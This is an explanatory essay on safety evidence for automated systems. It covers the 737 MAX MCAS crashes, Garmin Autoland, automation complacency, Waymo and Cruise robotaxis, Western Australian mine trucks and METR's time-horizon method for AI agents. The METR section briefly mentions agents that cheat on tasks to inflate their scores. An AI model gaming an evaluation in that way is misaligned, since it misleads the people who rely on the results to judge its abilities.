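A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Suppose one engine shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both in this way is $0.00032 \times 0.001 = 3.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per flight. Adding the risk of independent failures brings the total to about 3.4 in 10 million, some 18 times the independent risk alone. (Defense Daily mistakenly put the increase at 1,668 times, though its warning about shared causes is sound.) Shared causes would make up more than half of the risk even if they accounted for only one shutdown in 16,000.

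Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the risk of two independent engine failures to a quarter, because both terms in the multiplication fall, but it only halves the common-cause risk. EASA acknowledges that accidents involving propulsion have come mainly from events outside the independent calculation, such as common causes, human error and engines that burst and damage something else.

Extra engines are not a complete defence either. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines TriStar with 172 people on board lost all three engines near Miami. Mechanics had fitted a part of the oil system to each engine without its rubber seals, and all three leaked. The crew restarted one engine in time to land. ICAO's *Approval Process* (2019) lists limits on "dual maintenance" among the ETOPS safeguards. Under these limits, the airline avoids having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit,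 or has someone else check the work.

Fuel is another shared cause of engine failure. In 2001 the crew of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic didn't realise it was leaking fuel, lost both engines and glided to a landing in the Azores. The FAA responded in its 2007 rule by requiring ETOPS aircraft to alert the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert.

In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. Both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" about one second apart (Ryan, *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, 2026). The preliminary report did not establish why. The Indian government has since told the Supreme Court that the investigation is in its final stage (NDTV Profit, *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Whatever the cause, a low shutdown rate for each engine does not protect an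 aircraft when something cuts the fuel to both.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX carried two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but the software involved in two fatal crashes used only one of them on each flight. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the controls lighter than certification rules allow. To compensate, Boeing added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

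In Boeing's first design, MCAS acted only when angle of attack and acceleration were both high, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and removed the acceleration condition, so a single false angle-of-attack reading could set it off. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the tail from moving against the pilot, but Boeing disabled that protection for MCAS.

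On October 29, 2018, a replacement sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the captain repeatedly brought it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered MCAS less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The night before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, turned off the tail's electric motor with two cockpit switches, and landed safely.

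Boeing then told airlines to use those switches, and the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on March 10, 2019. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail with the hand wheel. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The switches were a control point, in the terms used for the inbox agent, but using them also cut off the motor the crew needed to recover.

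Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's dependence on one sensor, its absence from the pilots' manuals, an incorrectly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. Ethiopia's investigators also blamed MCAS. US investigators agreed that it had played a central part but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. The objection is reasonable, although Boeing had designed the system assuming that crews would respond correctly and quickly. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a reaction within four seconds, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

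The committee also described a financial reason for Boeing not to draw attention to MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, and more attention to a new flight control system would have made that requirement more likely. Boeing therefore treated training as a cost to avoid, much as people who think safety reduces capability would predict. The FAA grounded the MAX from March 13, 2019 to November 18, 2020. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than it would have saved by avoiding simulator training.

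The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts once for each genuine high reading instead of repeatedly, and it can now move the tail only as far as a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. Boeing also added a warning when the sensors disagree, and pilots now train for these failures in a simulator. These changes restored the pilots' authority without reducing the aircraft's speed or range.

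### Garmin Autoland

Autoland takes over far more of the flight than MCAS did, but it announces its actions to everyone on board, and a pilot can take back control by pressing the ordinary autopilot disconnect button. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, built it for smaller aircraft in which the only pilot might collapse. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. It takes account of weather, fuel and runway length to choose an airport, then broadcasts its plan by radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop.

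Garmin spent years developing and test-flying Autoland before announcing it in October 2019. The FAA approved it for its first aircraft, the Piper M600, in May 2020. That approval covered only the M600, so Garmin and the manufacturers had to show that Autoland worked on each additional type, with its own handling, engines and brakes.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. Cabin pressure dropped rapidly and the system engaged, as heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports. The pilots, who were conscious, put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged. The operator praised their "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted in Thurber's (2025) *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.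 AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reflected the mistaken first account, which matched the aircraft's automated radio call.

Autoland was wrong about the pilots but still landed the aircraft safely. The mistake did little harm because the pilots could have taken over at any moment, and because a false emergency mostly inconveniences other traffic. One landing is little evidence of how often Autoland would succeed, since a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of landing safely once. Confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from the test landings and the examination of its design.

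### Dependable automation and unready people

A pilot is a useful safeguard only when ready to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave those people to handle whatever could not be automated. Operators are supposed to watch the system and step in when it fails, but people are poor at watching something that almost never goes wrong. Bainbridge cited evidence that attention declines within about half an hour. Operators' manual skills also fade without practice, and they lose track of what the system has been doing, which they need to know to take over well. She added that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training.

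Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, used a simplified flight simulator to test how well people notice an automated system's failures. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures. When volunteers only had to watch the engines, they caught most failures, so they were able to see the faults but missed them when their attention was divided. The volunteers weren't airline pilots, and the automation failed much more often than any certified system would.

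Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising faulty instruments. The results are closer to Bainbridge's concern about operators losing track of the situation than to the popular idea that pilots forget how to fly.

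Both problems contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's three airspeed probes over the Atlantic at about the same time, another common-cause failure, and the autopilot disconnected. The readings returned within about a minute, but by then the pilot flying had pulled the nose up. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

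Not every study finds this trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning report that licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator performed no worse when the automation that failed was more extensive. They suggest that results from students doing simple laboratory tasks may not apply to trained professionals. How much readiness declines probably depends on training and on what else people have to do.

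More reliable automation can be worth having even if it leaves pilots less ready to take over. Suppose a system fails on 100 flights in a million and pilots mishandle one failure in 20, which causes five accidents. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but the pilots, out of practice, mishandle three failures in ten. There are now ten failures and three accidents per million flights. Accidents have fallen by 40%, much less than the 90% fall in failures, and they would have risen if the pilots had mishandled more than half of the failures.

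### What certification costs

The FAA estimated that its 2007 ETOPS rule would cost $20.9 million over 16 years. That is very little for the industry, but the rule mostly put existing practice into law, so the figure excludes what manufacturers and airlines were already spending on engines, maintenance and training. Time was often the greater burden. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulates the required 250,000 engine-hours in about four months, whereas a fleet of ten needs almost three and a half years.

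Boeing did not want to wait for that experience with the 777, and the FAA created a second route, "early ETOPS", that lets manufacturers replace time in service with extensive testing. In EASA's version, the engine goes through 3,000 simulated flights with its rotors out of balance, plus three simulated diversions of the maximum length. Engineers then take it apart and identify anything that could have caused a shutdown. The manufacturer also has to show that it has corrected relevant faults from its earlier aircraft. Because manufacturers gathered more safety evidence before the first passenger flight, airlines could fly long ocean routes a year or more sooner.

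Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Even though the process took five years, the FAA did not recognise the danger of MCAS, partly because Boeing changed the system during certification and some of the FAA staff who assessed it did not fully understand the later version. An international panel of regulators criticised the FAA for reviewing the changes piece by piece instead of evaluating MCAS as a complete system. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

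### Components that learn from data

The evidence is harder to gather for software, because software doesn't wear out at a steady rate as an engine does. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours. Regulators rely instead on evidence about how engineers built the software. Under DO-178C, the main industry standard, developers of the most critical software must trace every piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise each condition that can change a decision.

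A neural network doesn't fit that approach because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of parameters, and nobody can trace an individual one to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance, EASA proposes "learning assurance" to fill this gap. The developer defines the network's operating domain, shows that the training data represent it, tests the network on separate data and monitors it in service for inputs outside the domain. The guidance covers applications that assist a person or work in a team with one, but not EASA's third category, applications that act with little or no human oversight. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

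The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A learned component can go through approval like any other part, with a new review when its developer retrains it. Approval of a learning component would have to cover versions that do not exist yet, and the FAA wants to gain experience with learned components first. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility for safety must stay with the people who design and operate the system.

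Testing cannot cover every input, but for small neural networks a mathematical proof can cover all those in a range that engineers specify, including ones that no test pilot would think to try. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Their program proved, for example, that certain networks would never advise a turn in the wrong direction under specified conditions. It also found a case in which one network broke a required property, and it ran out of time on another. Such a proof cannot show that the engineers specified the right property. The requirements for MCAS had this flaw, since the system was following them when it pushed the nose down on a false reading.

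## Driverless taxis and mine trucks

Thousands of driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American cities, although nobody sits ready to take over and their software depends on large neural networks, which aviation regulators have barely begun to approve. On September 30, 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave two companies, Waymo and Cruise, permits to sell rides in autonomous cars (California DMV, 2021). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is now the clear leader in the United States. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, took its driverless cars off the road two years after receiving its permit, and General Motors has since closed the taxi business.

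### Where Waymo may drive

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 4 car does all the driving without human supervision, but only within an operating domain. Waymo enlarged its domain in steps, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. It did not offer freeway rides until November 2025.

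Driverless taxi companies need permission to expand into new territory, much as airlines need approval to fly twin-engine airliners on routes with longer diversion times. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's revised passenger safety plan in August for a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The DMV had already approved the area and the vehicle.

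By November 2026 Waymo's fleet had 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) puts the company in 15 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13, citing the company. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

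### Crashes compared with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison from Waymo's researchers, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They used police records and traffic counts from the same areas for human drivers, excluding freeways.

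The researchers made several adjustments so that they could compare the two sets of data. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so they raised the human injury rate. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. Finally, they counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's log of its own fleet gives the second rate, and comparing it with the first would make an average fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

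Kusano and colleagues found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, than expected from human drivers' crash rates. Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
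| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row represents about three crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. The company is assessing its own cars, but it publishes the data. The most debatable adjustment is the correction for unreported injuries, and without it the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

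Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurers' institute, reached a similar result with a different method in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher, though that figure is based on just two crashes. The judgements were subjective, but insurance claims, which don't depend on them, also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises research covering 25.3 million miles, in which claims against Waymo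 were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injuries than claims against human drivers.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives as well as an attentive person. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the second difference is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance. The benchmarks from police records exclude freeways, and Waymo's cities have had little snow.

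### How many miles are enough?

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same cities had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes over that distance is therefore weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than human drivers'.

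A simple rule gives the strength of a clean record. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies $e^{-np} = 0.05$, so $np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is no higher than about

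$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An inbox agent that has handled 300 messages without a mistake may still make one in every hundred. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing that autonomous cars are no worse takes

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

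without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance that the test detects it, takes about 11 billion miles, because the fleet now has to have enough deaths for the difference to stand out from chance.

The required distance also depends on the benchmark death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to 224 million. A single death would raise it from 275 million to about 435 million, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

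Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's figure but were not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but police records also count stopped vehicles, so leaving the crash out would bias the comparison. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because they are common enough for a difference between three and 58 to be meaningful. A similar reduction in deaths is likely, though the mileage alone is not enough to prove it.

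The 3/n rule is also valid only if the system stays the same throughout the test. If a car drives 275 million miles on a dozen versions of its software, no single version has driven the full distance the test requires.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

A new software version can change how a driverless car behaves, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as every release from August 20, 2025 until the release of November 5, which was not affected. Cars running the affected software sometimes drove past buses that had stopped for children, although none hit anyone. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school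 bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix.

Other failures involved roads that had changed since the car's last visit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026. In May Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. It also suspended freeway rides after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as the company's sixth.

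Freeway rides resumed later in the year, but the fix was not good enough. On November 5 three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

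On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on November 6.

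All of this is consistent with the crash statistics, which exclude freeways, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail consistently in one unusual situation. Every Waymo on the same software release is likely to misread the same closure in the same way, as three did at Burlingame, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. This is a common-cause failure, and a company with 20,000 cars would repeat it more often than one with 4,488.

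The DMV could restrict Waymo without closing it down. It removed freeways from the operating domain and left surface streets in. To get freeways back, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

### Help from outside the car

Waymo employs remote staff, but they don't normally steer. When the software can't determine what to do, it sends a question and camera images to a worker, who answers it or suggests a path. The software can reject the suggestion and keeps control of the car throughout, so a slow connection doesn't leave a moving car without a driver. However, the staff can give wrong answers. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin sent a remote worker a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to federal investigators'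 preliminary account.

A remote-help team large enough for ordinary days may also be too small when one event leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's software treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but some cars first sent a request for a person to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much the companies depend on remote staff, because the federal crash data do not distinguish remote driving from remote advice, as Teoh and colleagues point out.

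California has given its emergency services some control over driverless cars. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Firefighters working at a scene need this control more than they need the cars to have a low annual crash rate.

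### Cruise and the collision of October 2023

Cruise expanded faster than Waymo in San Francisco. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides there, more than a year before Waymo. In August 2023 the state allowed both to sell driverless rides across the city at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

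On October 2 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible way to reduce risk after most minor collisions, since a stopped car in traffic is a hazard, but it was the wrong response to this one. A person who had felt the impact would have got out to look.

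Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played a video of the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings did not mention it. They expected the regulators to see it in the video, but a poor internet connection may have prevented that. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

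On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors it admitted submitting a false report and paid $500,000. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service that December. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Waymo is the only autonomous vehicle company that now has a deployment permit.

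### Did caution cost less?

Cruise's car did not start the accident that preceded its programme's shutdown, and the company might have kept its permits if it had described the whole accident. Teoh and colleagues therefore oversimplify Cruise's case when they write that single crashes were enough to shut down its programme and that of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Waymo's handling of a later collision supports this. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported the collision the same day, according to NHTSA. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, and the service continued. This collision was less severe, since Waymo reported only minor injuries to the child, whereas the woman in San Francisco was badly hurt. Even so, because Waymo's report was honest,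 regulators could investigate the car without also having to investigate whether the company had misled them.

Cruise may also have had worse software. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's driverless cars were the likely or possible main contributor in 22% of their reportable crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Both percentages are based on small numbers of crashes, and Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where streets are difficult. Teoh and colleagues had no comparable mileage for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate.

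Waymo also had more money and time. It began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and its parent has funded it through long periods with little revenue. GM also had a car business to fund. When it gave up on Cruise, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then Cruise had returned to some roads with human supervisors, so the loss of its permits did not end the business by itself. It did set Cruise back a year, during which Waymo pulled ahead.

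Two companies are too few to show how much of the difference each of these causes explains. It is easier to compare what each company lost through its choices. Waymo lost about 14 months of paid driverless rides in San Francisco by starting more slowly. Cruise lost all the driverless service it might have sold after October 2023 because it failed to control its expansion and tell regulators what had happened. Waymo has not always been cautious either. It returned to freeways with a fix that did not work, and has lost its freeway service as a result.

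### The case against waiting

When companies delay driverless cars to improve their software, people continue to die on the roads, and the companies' accounts leave those deaths out. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expect autonomous cars to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' safety record.

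Kalra and Groves (2017), also at RAND, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled the effect of allowing autonomous cars on US roads once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the model under many assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these scenarios, and over 30 years the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

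A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year. If cars that are 10% safer drive a tenth of all miles for five years, they save

$$5 \times 40{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2{,}000 \text{ lives}.$$

Suppose the cars later become 90% safer and drive half of all miles, which saves $40{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 18{,}000$ lives a year. If early release brings that stage forward by one year, because the cars improve with experience and people get used to them, the total gain is 20,000 lives, of which 18,000 come from reaching that stage sooner.

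The standard reply is that a bad early crash could turn the public or regulators against the technology. Kalra and Groves acknowledge this danger but leave it out of their main results. In the simplified version, a disaster that delayed the later stage by three years would lead to 54,000 additional deaths. Early release would still be better if the chance of such a disaster was below 37% ($20{,}000 / 54{,}000$). But if early release did not speed up the later stage, it would save only 2,000 lives, and the threshold would fall to about 4%. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much the cars improve through use and how long a disaster would delay them.

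Cruise's history weakens the reply as an argument about society. Waymo kept expanding in the same city after Cruise collapsed. The damage fell mainly on Cruise itself, so a company has more reason than the public to fear its own early disaster.

A more serious difficulty is knowing whether a car is 10% safer. Detecting an improvement that small from deaths alone would take around 50 billion miles of driving. No company can drive that far before release, so a regulator who accepts RAND's argument has to rely on injuries, minor crashes, simulation and the developer's account of how it tested the car. That evidence may be good enough, but a company that wrongly believes its car is 10% safer could just as easily be releasing one that is 10% more dangerous.

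The model also compares safety levels for the whole country, but companies can first release a car where it already drives well. Waymo carried passengers on Phoenix streets for five years before offering them freeway rides. Restricting where the cars operate saves some of the lives that would be lost by waiting and limits the harm one fault can do, but it can't save anyone on the excluded roads.

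### Haul trucks in Western Australia

Iron ore mines in Western Australia have taken this approach much further by changing the roads to suit the machines. Rio Tinto began trying driverless haul trucks there in 2008, and BHP and Fortescue followed. The trucks can carry more than 200 tonnes and repeat the same trips between diggers, crushers and waste dumps. A central control system gives each truck a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it.

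The state's mining regulator published a code of practice in 2015, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, which focuses largely on keeping people and machines apart. Mines mark off an autonomous zone with barriers, earth banks or gates, and nobody may enter without authorisation. Vehicles with drivers transmit their position, so the control system can slow or stop a driverless truck whose path would cross theirs. People who work in the zone also have radio devices that can stop the driverless trucks in an emergency. Smaller vehicles must generally give way to the trucks, as they do at mines with human truck drivers.

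Mine trucks can stop safely in almost any uncertain situation. If a truck loses its radio connection or detects an object it cannot classify, it halts, and the mine mainly loses production. But a taxi that stops on a freeway may cause a crash, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. Cruise's taxi dragged the woman while moving towards the kerb to avoid obstructing traffic.

Driverless trucks are not completely separated from people, because mines still need workers to water and grade the roads and repair equipment. In 2014 a driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart and collided with it. The cart's driver had not known which way the truck would go, and the regulator criticized how the mine managed road changes in the control system. The truck was following its assigned route, just as the software on the 737 MAX was following its requirements. Early in 2019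 driverless trucks collided with each other at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine and at BHP's Jimblebar mine, but no one was injured. Press reports linked the Jimblebar collision to heavy rain, which can make every truck on a site take longer to stop than the control system allows for.

Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, argued in *Human-Systems Integration for the Safe Implementation of Automation* (2020) that mines should design automated systems around the people who work with them. The water cart incident supports his argument, because a stop button is little use to a driver who has no reason to press it until the truck has already turned.

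Most output figures come from the companies. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck, with loading and haulage costs about 15% lower. The extra 700 hours are roughly 8% of the hours in a year, which is plausible for a machine that doesn't stop for meals or shift changes. The 15% is harder to assess without knowing how the company separated the effect of automation from other improvements at the same mines. Neither figure suggests that fences and stop devices made the trucks unprofitable, and the mines could not have run trucks of that size with nobody in the cab without them. But this record applies only inside the fence. On a public road, the same truck would meet cyclists and cars that don't transmit their position, and most of the rules that keep it safe would no longer work.

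## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete

Regulators can compare driverless taxis with human drivers per mile driven, but software agents have no such obvious unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a task half the time. METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates is among the best-known evidence that AI is advancing quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, but also proposes changes to the statistics behind it.

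### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

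METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the result is two hours. When METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates how long it would take.

An agent then attempts each task several times. The original study used eight attempts, and METR has more recently used six. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check for runs where the agent cheated, since counting those as successes would inflate the score.

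METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the agent's results. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate $p$:

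$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon for an agent with $\beta = 1$ and a sixteenth as long for an agent with $\beta = 0.5$.

A five-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, measured by how long the task takes a person, and not how long the agent can work alone, as people often assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task in an hour. Another agent might run all night and still have a horizon of ten minutes. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where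 each repair reveals a new problem.

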